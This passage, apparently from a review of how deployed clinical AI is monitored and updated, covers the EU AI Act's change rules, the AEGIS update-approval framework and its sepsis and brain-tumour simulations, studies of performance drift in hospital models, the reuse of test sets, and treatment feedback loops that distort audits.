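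The Act is less clear about changes that the documentation leaves out. Under its definition, an unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Extending an adult sepsis alert to children would plainly alter its purpose. A retrained model whose sensitivity is 78% instead of 80% is harder to classify, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy without giving a number. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers models that stay fixed in use but are retrained once a year by the maker, since these do not obviously "continue to learn". A maker could argue that planned retraining is not a substantial modification even if the exemption does not apply. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, note that the ambiguity remains, although European advisory groups on devices and AI have begun to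 issue joint guidance.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Makers must now meet them by December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as the triage of emergency patients. The deadline is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under existing EU product law, which includes most AI in medical devices.

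Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that a medical AI system has to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's separate regulation on medical devices. A change that Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts from a new assessment may therefore still need a review as a change to the device.

### AEGIS and its rules for each new version

A plan is useful only if it leads to a definite decision on each new version. Afdideh and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, designed AEGIS to turn the American and European provisions into rules that a computer can apply. Each time a maker retrains a model, AEGIS checks whether the new version may be released and whether the version already released is still safe.

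It sorts patient data into three sets. The model learns from the training set, which grows over time. A fixed "golden" set never enters training, so every version is tested on the same cases. The drifting set is the newest batch of patients. The maker uses it to check whether the patients or the model's performance has changed, then adds it to the training set.

The rules compare the new version's results with several limits and return the first decision whose conditions it meets. In the researchers' sepsis example, the decisions are:

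- Reject, if sensitivity on the fixed set is below 65%.
- Clinical review, if sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version.
- Conditional approval, with closer monitoring, if between 30% and 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, or if there are concerns about fairness or about how the model reaches its predictions.
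- Approve, if none of these applies.

The released version has a separate alarm. It goes off if that version's performance on the newest batch is below the floor or well below its result on the fixed set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. Checking the released version separately from new ones helps people decide what to do when it fails. If a new version passes, the maker should release it quickly. If the new version fails too, the hospital has no safe model to switch to and needs its fallback.

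However, the alarm as the researchers define it tests the last version to receive full approval. If the maker has since released a version with conditional approval, the alarm tests a model that hospitals no longer use. A maker that adopted these rules should test both versions.

The team tried AEGIS on public intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. It reserved 4,067 patients' records as the fixed set and trained the first model on half of the rest. It then ran ten rounds of retraining, first with real data and later with mixed or deliberately damaged data designed to produce each decision.

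| Iteration | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Inputs that shifted | Decision | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First 8,134 patients | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 1–5 | About 1,626 patients each time, same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 41% | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0% | Clinical review | No |
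| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 100% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | 3% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 100% | Reject | Yes |

In iteration 10, the researchers reversed most of the sepsis labels in the new batch and added random noise to the inputs. The batch made up just over half of the training set, and the resulting model found only 43% of septic patients. The 65% floor blocked it, and the alarm showed that the released version was also failing on the corrupted batch. But in this simulation, every batch stayed in the training set even if the model was blocked, so the next version would have learned from the same false labels. Under AEGIS, experts are supposed to check the labels before a batch enters training, and in a real hospital that check would matter more than the floor.

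The approval in iteration 8 contradicts the team's own rules, which allowed sensitivity to fall no more than 1.5 points below the first version's 0.723. Iteration 8 had a sensitivity of 0.697, a drop of 2.6 points. Iteration 7 went to clinical review for a drop of 2.1 points, and iteration 8 should have gone too, with the alarm still on. The mistake would also have affected later checks, because each full approval resets the level with which AEGIS compares the released version. That level would have dropped from 0.753 to 0.697.

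The drift limits also have a gap. A shift in 50% of the inputs leads to conditional approval and a shift in 95% sets off the alarm, but a shift in 80% does neither. Anyone can find such errors because the team published its limits and results, which is a good argument for writing the rules down. The errors are also a reason for someone other than the maker to check how a plan behaves before anyone relies on it.

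Iteration 9 shows that a version can pass every rule and still be worse for staff. The paper describes its metrics as restored, and sensitivity did rise to 0.824. But out of every 1,000 patients without sepsis, the first version would have raised false alarms for 67 and this one for 144. It passed because the rules compared only its sensitivity with the first version's and required specificity only to stay above 60%. The AUROC hardly moved in the first ten iterations (0.919 to 0.924), so most of the change came from where each retraining set the alert threshold. A hospital should ask for a limit on how far false alarms may rise above the baseline.

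Some of the outcomes could also have been due to chance. The team compared point estimates with the limits and justified this by the size of the fixed set. But sensitivity is calculated only from septic patients. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training set (8.8%), the fixed set had about 360 septic patients, and a tolerance of 1.5 percentage points equals about five patients.

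For real use with smaller samples, Afdideh and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which an update passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change in performance lies above the largest acceptable loss. Suppose the sepsis plan tolerates a loss of 2 points, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of septic patients. The test would then need about 1,960 septic patients to give an equally good update a four-in-five chance of passing. The invented hospital would take almost three years to see that many, while 20 such hospitals could do it in seven weeks. This is a strong practical argument for having makers run these tests.

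The team also applied AEGIS to a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Here it used only approval, rejection and the alarm, reasoning that a model for planning treatment should either be good enough or not be used. The fixed set had 200 scans of already treated patients, and the team measured the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, from 0 to 1. The overlap rose to 0.726 by iteration 6, when the team had used all its other scans of treated patients. It then began adding scans taken before surgery, and the first 200 raised the overlap to 0.742 in iteration 7. As the team added more, overlap on the new scans reached 0.931, but on the fixed set it fell to about 0.70, and the rules rejected every later version.

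Those rejections protected patients like the ones in the fixed set, but they also blocked versions that may have been better for patients awaiting surgery. A plan should state which patients the device is for and include enough of each group in the fixed set, because making that choice afterwards would mean changing the limits.

Neither experiment is evidence about patient safety. The sepsis model used measurements from the whole intensive-care stay, including those taken after sepsis had begun, so its AUROC of 0.92 is weak evidence that it could give early warning. The limits were illustrative, and the researchers adjusted one of the drift limits after seeing the early iterations, though this did not change any decision. In iterations 8 and 10, the shift and the released version's failure appeared in the same batch, so AEGIS gave no advance warning, although the paper reports that it detected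 drift before performance fell. The simulation does show that a computer can apply such rules to two very different kinds of model, and that a separate alarm can expose a situation that a single verdict on the new version would hide.

### Updating a system during a trial

Clinical trials have a similar problem, because a trial may last for years while better versions appear every few months. Researchers normally freeze the model for the whole trial, so they may end up with good evidence about a version that nobody wants to use. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Jacob Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the system change during the trial. The trial would test the model, its users and how they work together. The system would keep learning from new data and users' feedback, and researchers would monitor it throughout. The proposal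 builds on adaptive drug trials, in which researchers may change a dose or drop a treatment under rules they set at the start.

A trial protocol could extend a change plan from accuracy to patients' outcomes. It could state when the team may update the system, which tests a new version must pass before the team uses it with patients, and which results would stop the trial. Patients in the trial would benefit from improvements, and researchers would learn whether the updating process itself was safe.

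However, updating the AI during a trial makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a sepsis alert shortens the wait for antibiotics by 10 minutes in the first half of a trial and, after an update, by 40 minutes in the second half. The average of 25 minutes describes neither version. A hospital that wants to buy the new version has evidence from only half the patients, so the margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide as if the whole trial had tested that version. The trial provides better evidence of what happens to patients when a hospital adopts the alert along with this way of updating it.

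The timing of an update can also make it look more effective than it is. If the team updates the alert after an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better even if the update does nothing. Comparing patients with and without the alert in the same month removes the effect of changes in general care, but not the effect of an unlucky month for the alert itself. The team could avoid this by updating on fixed dates, or by randomly assigning wards to the old and new versions for a while. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a proposal, not a completed trial, so its practical burden remains uncertain. The proposal seems best suited to systems whose outcomes are known within days, since the team needs results from one version before it can judge the next.

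### Unforeseen changes, local conditions and gradual decline

A common objection is that a plan covers only the changes its authors foresaw. Nobody writing one in 2019, for example, would have listed a pandemic that changed what a fever was likely to indicate. As Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, a model provider's new release can also alter products built on language models, and a product's maker can hardly describe in detail a model that doesn't exist yet.

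Supporters can reply that a plan needs to foresee only the remedy, not the cause. When a software upgrade tripled an AI mammography reader's recall rate, the remedy was a new threshold. A plan could allow the maker to reset the threshold after any shift in recalls, provided that sensitivity on recent scans stays within an agreed limit. The same plan would cover an upgrade, a new scanner or an unforeseen cause. This argument is convincing for thresholds and for retraining with the same inputs. It is much weaker for replacing a whole language model, because the replacement may introduce kinds of error that the agreed tests do not cover. For such changes, the ordinary review is slower but safer. Somebody also still has to monitor or audit the system, because a plan can't detect the shift that makes a remedy necessary.

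Critics also object that a plan binds the maker but not the hospital, which can still buy a new scanner, change its laboratory methods or replace experienced nurses with temporary staff. An update can also pass the maker's tests but fail at a particular hospital. Suppose a new sepsis model reaches 85% sensitivity at 19 hospitals and 65% at a 20th, whose laboratory reports results differently. The average is 84%, above the old version's 80%, so the update passes. But at the 20th hospital, the alert now misses 21 septic patients a month instead of 12.

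A plan can deal with part of this, since the IMDRF's principles allow it to specify local versions and how the maker and the hospital will work together on them. A hospital can also use its purchase contract to demand results for its own type of equipment and the right to stay on the old version until it has run its own check. Dennstädt and colleagues explain that European hospitals will also have duties under the AI Act, including monitoring the system in use. But local checks use up some of the time that the plan saved, and software that does not count as a medical device has no authorised plan, so the contract may be the only agreement for many note-drafting systems.

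The most serious danger may be a series of small losses. Suppose a plan lets each version of the sepsis alert lose up to 2 percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version. If each update loses 1 point, they all pass, but after ten updates sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%, and the alert misses six more patients a month than when the regulator authorised it. If the plan instead compares every version with the original 80%, the third update fails at 77%.

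The FDA's guidance addresses this by asking makers to assess the changes together as well as one at a time. Its rules for new devices also help. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already on the market. Brown and Szewczyk explain that if the older device had a change plan, makers must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any of the planned changes. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in its own right, makers may compare later devices with that version. A maker could therefore move the starting point by getting each new version cleared, although the FDA would review each one.

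If new versions are compared only with the original, they can lose any improvement made since and still pass. In the AEGIS simulation, sensitivity had reached 75.3% by iteration 5, but a later version could fall to 70.8% without triggering a review under the fixed comparison. The brain tumour rules avoided this by also requiring each new version to match the last approved one. A plan should include both comparisons and allow for chance in each. It also needs a way to renew the fixed cases, because they become a weaker test as the maker uses them repeatedly.

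## How deployed systems have changed in use

The three views rest on different assumptions about how deployed systems go wrong. If performance falls gradually, scheduled audits work well. An alert whose sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% over two years loses only 1.25 percentage points between quarterly audits, if the decline is steady. If performance falls suddenly and for no known reason, the next scheduled audit comes, on average, half an interval after the drop, so continuous monitoring works better. If performance falls mainly when people change how they work, hospitals should test after each such change, provided that someone notices it. Advance plans depend on the same few remedies, such as recalibration, continuing to work.

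### Four unchanged systems in one organisation

Few researchers have followed deployed systems for long enough to see how they change. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody retrained them, moved their thresholds or changed their intended use in that time. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours and puts those above a threshold on a list for the ward team. System B sends alerts about sepsis. System C helps outpatient clinics reach a diagnosis from laboratory results and patient records. System D uses CT and MRI scans to estimate the risk of an adverse outcome within 30 days. The four systems together made about 1.8 million predictions.

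| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first six months | AUROC afterwards | Slope at validation | Slope, first six months | Slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (deterioration) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D (scan-based risk) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

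All four systems got worse on both measures. In Systems A and B, calibration (how well predicted risks match observed rates) worsened first. Their AUROCs barely moved in the first six months, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have seen almost nothing wrong. System D's AUROC, by contrast, fell by 0.03 in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with the ideal value of 1.

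System A's calibration intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36, but Kopanitsa does not say how it was estimated, so it is unclear whether the predicted risks became too high or too low. Under the usual definition, predictions were too high overall, and a typical patient with a predicted risk of 10% had a true risk of about 7%. If the intercept was estimated together with the slope, as some analysts do, the same figures would mean a true risk of about 13%. The ward would get needless alerts in the first case and miss patients in the second.

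Kopanitsa describes the decline as gradual. Across the four systems, the calibration slope averaged 0.08 below its validation value over the first three months, 0.11 below over the first six and 0.14 below over the first nine. If each month is weighted equally, the gap was about 0.08 in the first quarter, 0.14 in the second and 0.20 in the third. It averaged 0.23 over the period after month six, so most of the decline seems to have come in the first nine months. A hospital that waited a year for its first audit would have found the problem after most of the decline had occurred. This supports auditing frequently in the first year and less often later if the results settle.

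Some of the early drop in performance may come from gaps in live data rather than from drift. Validation data are often more complete, so a model can do worse from its first day. A baseline from running the model silently on live data would have separated this effect from later changes.

A gradual decline in average performance can also hide sudden local drops. Suppose a hospital has ten wards, and each month one more of them starts entering vital signs later in the shift, which immediately makes the alert less accurate there. The alert's accuracy across the hospital will decline in a nearly straight line for ten months. Kopanitsa analysed the results by month but not by ward, so the gradual overall decline could have consisted of sudden drops in individual wards, caused by changed routines.

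### Why missing and late data tracked the decline

Kopanitsa compared the fall in calibration slope with changes in the data and in the patients, and expressed each link as a standardised coefficient. Zero means no link, and a more negative number means the slope fell further as the measure rose. For missing inputs, the coefficients ranged from −0.42 in System A to −0.21 in System D. For patient demographics, they were between −0.06 and −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Late data was clearly linked to the decline in every system except C. Measures of missing, late and unavailable data explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, depending on which system Kopanitsa left out of the analysis, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of the patient population.

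A plausible mechanism is that the model fills in missing inputs with typical values. In Systems A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. If a patient's high lactate result arrives after the model has run, for example, a model that used a typical value instead will rate him as less ill than he is. A check on demographics would not detect this, because his age and sex are unchanged.

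But patient characteristics may have explained little of the decline here because they hardly changed. The share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% for System A and between 6.4% and 7.0% for System B. Changes in patient characteristics might explain far more at a hospital that had just merged with another. Kopanitsa accepts that the results do not make population change irrelevant.

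Kopanitsa wants hospitals to use missing and late data as the first warning of problems and to confirm them later from outcomes. An early warning would help most where outcomes take a long time to arrive, but the links with missing data were strongest in Systems A and B, whose outcomes were usually available within three days and two weeks respectively. The link was weaker in System C, where confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks. The paper reports that the signals changed before or alongside calibration, but not how many weeks of warning they gave. Counting missing inputs is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and points to a fault that the hospital can often repair.

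### Other explanations for the decline

This is one author's study of one organisation. Kopanitsa does not name the systems or their makers, so other hospitals can't check whether they use the same ones. The analysis shows only associations, so missing data may have increased along with something else that caused the harm, such as staff turnover. The figures are monthly, which leaves only 18 to 24 data points per system for comparing up to six measures.

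Kopanitsa excluded systems with frequent retraining or threshold changes. A study of unchanged models has to do this, but the results describe systems that nobody maintained. They do not show how much performance declines under ordinary maintenance, or whether the excluded systems had been getting worse faster.

The alerts may also have caused part of the apparent decline, because successful treatment makes a correct warning look wrong. If the ward team often prevents the deterioration that System A predicts, the system's calibration and AUROC will seem to get worse even though the model is as accurate as before. Slopes fell by 0.30 for Systems A and B, which prompted staff to act, and by 0.17 and 0.14 for Systems C and D, which only displayed their results. That pattern fits the treatment explanation, although A and B also had the largest increases in missing data. Kopanitsa acknowledges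 the problem but did not model it. If successful treatment accounts for much of the decline, suspending the alert would harm patients.

Even with these doubts, the study supports including calibration in every repeat evaluation. For those who favour agreeing changes in advance, it also suggests that regular recalibration is worth authorising from the start. Recalibration could correct System A's slope, but it could not reverse the 0.07 fall in System D's AUROC because it does not change how patients are ranked.

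### Degradation in 91% of simulated cases

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs, made by applying four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets. This figure is not the failure rate of clinical products. In thousands of simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from a later date and divided the later error by the error at training.

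Most of the datasets are not medical. Fifteen cover flight delays at American airports, eleven cover share prices, and others cover the weather in Basel. Only four come from a hospital, and they cover how long patients wait for an examination. None of the models predicts illness, and no clinician used any of them. The paper also sets no minimum rise in error for a pair to count as degraded, so the 91% may include changes too small to matter.

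Some models stayed accurate for years, and some got worse slowly. Others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while a simpler linear model remained accurate. If clinical models can fail in this way, a hospital that monitors only inputs or tests only after known changes will miss the failure. To catch it, the hospital has to check the model's results through scheduled audits or a chart of outcomes.

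Vela and colleagues also found yearly cycles in the errors of models that predicted patient waits and flight delays. A hospital that compares a winter audit with a summer baseline could mistake such a cycle for a decline. Comparing the same season in different years would avoid this.

### Evidence of stable performance

The best evidence that models can stay stable comes from two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialised heart and diabetes centre. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital and tested them on patients from later years, up to 2021. The records covered about 370,000 cases. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC between years. The community hospital's kidney injury model,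 for example, had an AUROC of 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

Calibration was less steady, as in Kopanitsa's study. It shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. The researchers calculated net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, and found no significant difference between years at the thresholds of interest. A measurable shift in calibration may therefore be too small to affect care, and a hospital should check whether it is before repeating a full evaluation.

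Performance may have stayed stable partly because of how the team chose the model's inputs. The team removed inputs that usually enter the record only after the condition has begun or doctors suspect it. It also removed strong confounders, such as whether a patient had received an unrelated laboratory test that only high-risk patients get. If a model does not rely on doctors' ordering habits, its performance should decline less when those habits change.

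However, the researchers simulated deployment using past records. Stored records may not show that a laboratory result reached the model too late, so the study could have missed the problem that Kopanitsa found. The team includes employees of Dedalus HealthCare, a hospital software company, and was testing its own models. In earlier work, the team compared live use with past data and found that average AUROC was only 0.6 percentage points lower in live use.

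GloSSI, a score that predicts infection after gastrointestinal surgery, also had steady results, but they provide little evidence of how it performs over time. McLean, Knight and colleagues (2024), in *Development and external validation of the ‘Global Surgical-Site Infection’ (GloSSI) predictive model*, report an AUROC of 0.738 in the 14,019 patients whose data they used to build it. In 8,464 other patients, the AUROC was 0.730 and the calibration slope was 1.008. The first group had surgery in 2016 and the second in 2014, so they tested the score on earlier patients than those they used to build it. They also did not follow the score in clinical use.

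The result does show that GloSSI transfers well to different patients. Everyone in the second group had emergency surgery, compared with 45% of the first. The score uses only the patient's general fitness and diabetes status, the type of operation, how contaminated it was and how long it took, with an adjustment for the country's income level. Staff know all of these by the end of the operation. A score with such inputs might also hold up well in use, because staff do not have to wait for a laboratory result to calculate it.

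*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of prediction models, found few studies that tracked a model for more than 12 months. It cites one with stable calibration slopes over about three years, but describes that period as the time patients were followed, which is different from how long the model was used. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of models that predict infections and other complications after abdominal surgery. Only nine reported calibration, so most of the others could not have revealed the kind of decline that affected Systems A and B.

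A lack of reported problems is weak evidence of stability. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, an appraisal of AI for antimicrobial resistance, argues that a deployment without continuous monitoring "should be regarded as unmonitored, not as stable".

A language model's stable average accuracy can hide changes in its individual answers. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested three general-purpose models, all since superseded, on the same fracture images twice, a month apart. None had a statistically significant overall shift towards right or wrong answers. But 12 of ChatGPT-5.2's answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, as did 32 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These changes may be unrelated to the month's gap, because such models' answers also vary between runs on the same day.

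### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

In one of the best-known failures of a deployed system, outside researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of septic patients. They tested it over a single period, so they could not show that its performance had declined. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the model as an example of strong internal validation followed by poor results in practice.

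*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the model's first version. That version had fixed coefficients, so the spread must come largely from differences in hospitals and testing methods. The lowest figure is probably from the strict test that excluded predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment.

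Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a different definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, researchers tested it on 227,091 inpatient stays at four American health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and the model produced many alerts, most of them false. The researchers recommend that every hospital validate the model locally.

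The newer scores are much better, but the definition changed, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from the model. The history supports a local evaluation before first use and another after each new version, but it doesn't show how often to test in between. If each hospital trains its own version, the maker can't test one model for all of them, so a change plan agreed in advance would need a test that every local version must pass.

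### COVID-19 as a natural experiment

The pandemic disrupted many hospitals within a few weeks while many of their models stayed the same, so researchers could compare how similar disruptions affected different systems. Across 24 American hospitals, the share of inpatients who triggered Epic's sepsis alert more than doubled, and the University of Michigan paused the alerts. But the average AUROC of the chest X-ray model in Mississauga barely changed, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found neither worse performance nor a surge in alerts at the two German hospitals.

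The American study counted alerts without checking whether they were correct, so it does not show that the pandemic made sepsis models less accurate. The German study measured accuracy, but on stored records.

A slow change can also harm a model more than a sudden one. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a model that estimates severe tooth loss from an American health survey. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and tested it unchanged on later surveys. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 79 cases of severe tooth loss for every 100 it predicted. Its average error briefly fell in 2020, which the researchers think may reflect changes in dental care during the pandemic. Although this was a research model and not a product in clinical use, it adds to the evidence from Kopanitsa and from Germany that calibration is often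 less stable than ranking.

The surge in sepsis alerts supports continuous monitoring, because a quarterly audit could have missed it for weeks. But the pandemic was common knowledge, so a hospital that tested its systems after every major known change would have had a reason to act in March 2020 without any statistical signal. Monitoring would have helped it decide which systems to test first when staff had little time. An advance plan could have sped up the remedy if it allowed the hospital to change the alert threshold whatever the cause of the surge.

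### A follow-up study that could decide the question

None of these studies compares the three approaches on the same systems. A study that did would enrol systems at many hospitals on the day they went live and keep following all of them, including any that were later retrained or withdrawn. The hospitals would save every input as the model received it, with its arrival time. Staff would log each change in software, equipment, staffing and practice without seeing the performance results, because people who knew when a model got worse would search harder for changes around that date. Doctors would confirm outcomes for a random sample of patients every month, using the same method throughout.

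The study would also have to separate a real decline in accuracy from the effects of treatment. Hospitals could introduce each system ward by ward, in random order, and run it on the wards still waiting without showing staff its predictions. Outcomes on those wards would show how accurate the predictions were when nobody acted on them. The comparison would end once every ward was using the system, so a slow rollout would give better evidence but delay any benefit to patients.

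Researchers could then work out which approach would have caught each decline first, how many patients the system would have missed in the meantime and how many false alarms staff would have had to investigate. If most declines came soon after a logged change, hospitals should rely mainly on testing after changes. Sudden declines with no logged cause would be a reason for continuous monitoring, and slow ones would be a reason for scheduled audits. If recalibration repeatedly restored performance, makers and regulators would have good reason to authorise it in advance.

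Such a study needs large hospitals or common outcomes. With 60 septic patients a month, the margin of error for each month's sensitivity is about 10 percentage points, too wide to show reliably whether a 10-point fall took a week or a year. With 600 patients, it is about 3 points. Researchers pooling ten smaller hospitals would have to line up the results by the date of each logged change. If they averaged the results by calendar month, sudden falls on different dates would look like one slow decline.

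## Whether a repeated test still measures the same thing

If an audit finds 80% sensitivity one year and 74% the next, the drop can be attributed to the system only if the test stayed the same. The test changes if developers tune the system to the reference cases, treatment alters the outcomes used as correct answers, the grader becomes stricter, or doctors redefine the disease.

Poor records make such changes hard to spot. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for AI models in general. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the reports omitted at least one setting needed to reproduce the score, such as the prompt template. A hospital has the same problem if its baseline record omits the prompt or the scoring rules.

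### Reference cases that wear out

Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a system, and each would be right about 80% of all patients. The developer tests them on the same 200 reference cases and keeps the one with the highest score. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to score about 85%. It is no better than the others, and on 200 new cases it would probably score about 80%. A hospital that used the 85% as its baseline would then go looking for a decline that never happened.

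The example assumes that the versions make unrelated mistakes. Real versions of a product share code and training data, so they tend to fail on the same patients. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 models that classify photographs in the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. With a similar overlap, the best of the 20 versions would appear to score about 83% instead of 85%.

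ImageNet also remained useful for ranking models after almost a decade of reuse. When other researchers built a new test set, the models that had done better on the old images still did better on the new ones. But the old set had 50,000 images, so even among 20 versions with unrelated errors, chance would raise the best version's score by only 0.3 points. Clinical reference sets often have a few hundred cases, so the effect would be larger.

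Running an unchanged system on the same cases again does not make the test less reliable. The test becomes less reliable when its results influence the next version, and this happens faster if developers study each failure and revise the system to fix it. Under the theoretical limits given by Mania and colleagues, going from 20 versions to 80 raises the possible error by about a fifth if developers choose all the versions in advance, but can double it if each version builds on earlier results.

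One protection is to keep some test cases sealed. Abou Mrad and colleagues want release decisions to rest on cases that played no part in choosing the new version. They warn that a sealed set loses its independence once its results start to guide revisions, and that rotating the cases does not prevent this. But developers can't learn from the errors in sealed cases, which may be the ones they most need to understand.

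Another protection is to collect fresh cases for every decision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a strict form of this rule. The developer freezes the new version before anyone draws the test cases, and if the result leads to a revision, the revised version needs new cases. The framework is theoretical and comes from outside medicine, but the rule is easy to adapt to clinical AI. Preparing 200 fresh cases would take clinicians about 220 hours if each case took as long as Hyperscribe's did.

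The third option is to reuse the cases but tell the developer very little. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), the developer learns only whether each version passed. The next version can differ depending on that result, so five tests in a row could involve any of 31 different versions. The simplest safeguard divides a 5% risk of approving a bad update equally among all 31, which leaves 0.16% for each. The test set then needs about 2.3 times as many cases to give a good update the same chance of passing as in a single test. For 20 tests in a row, it needs about six times as many, still far fewer than 20 fresh sets would require.

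Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce this drawback further. When a version passes, their method transfers its share of the permitted risk to later tests, and it accounts for the similarity between versions. In their experiments, it approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods while still controlling the risk of approving bad ones. But a developer told only that a version was rejected still doesn't know whether the problem was sensitivity, false alarms or one group of patients.

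Mistakes accumulate over many decisions even when each test uses fresh cases. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful update, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 harmful updates will pass. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls the resulting slow decline in performance "bio-creep" and reports that it occurred regularly in simulations of policies that did not control the error rate. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), standard ways of limiting the total risk work only if the patient population stays the same.

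Eventually the maker has to replace an overused test set. Before doing so, it should run the current version on both the old and new cases. If that version scores 80% on the old set and 76% on the new one, the four-point gap comes from differences between the cases or from earlier tuning to the old ones, so the maker should not count it as a decline. Lonkar proposes a similar "bridge test" for replacing the baseline version, in which the maker compares the new baseline directly with the old one and adds any loss to a running total.

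### Outcomes that the system has changed

Suppose the invented hospital's alert predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If nobody acted on the alert, 60 patients a month would develop shock. The alert flags 150 patients a month, including 48 of those 60. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents shock in 24 of the 48.

| | If nobody acted | In the hospital's records |
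|---|---|---|
| Flagged, developed shock | 48 | 24 |
| Flagged, no shock | 102 | 126 |
| Not flagged, developed shock | 12 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 32% | 16% |

The model is as accurate as before and helps prevent 24 cases of shock a month. But the 24 correct warnings that led to this are now counted as false alarms, and the measured sensitivity is below the hospital's 70% floor. If the hospital applied its rule mechanically, it would switch the alert off.

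*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) also describes the opposite problem, in which a harmful model looks accurate. In its example, a model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. These patients go without it and die, so an audit would find the model's prediction accurate, and the retrained model puts the next patient's chance at 0%.

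*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still discriminate well after deployment. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nothing. Perfectly stable calibration may therefore mean staff are ignoring an alert.

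Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated the effect on later models. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems and varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatment worked. They held sensitivity at 90% in the first two scenarios:

- When they retrained a model that predicts death, its specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one round.
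- When they built a model of death after a kidney injury model had been in use, its specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- When they used both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The ranges are wide because the results depend on assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. Still, the third scenario implies that one alert's audit result can change because the hospital has switched on another alert. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected.

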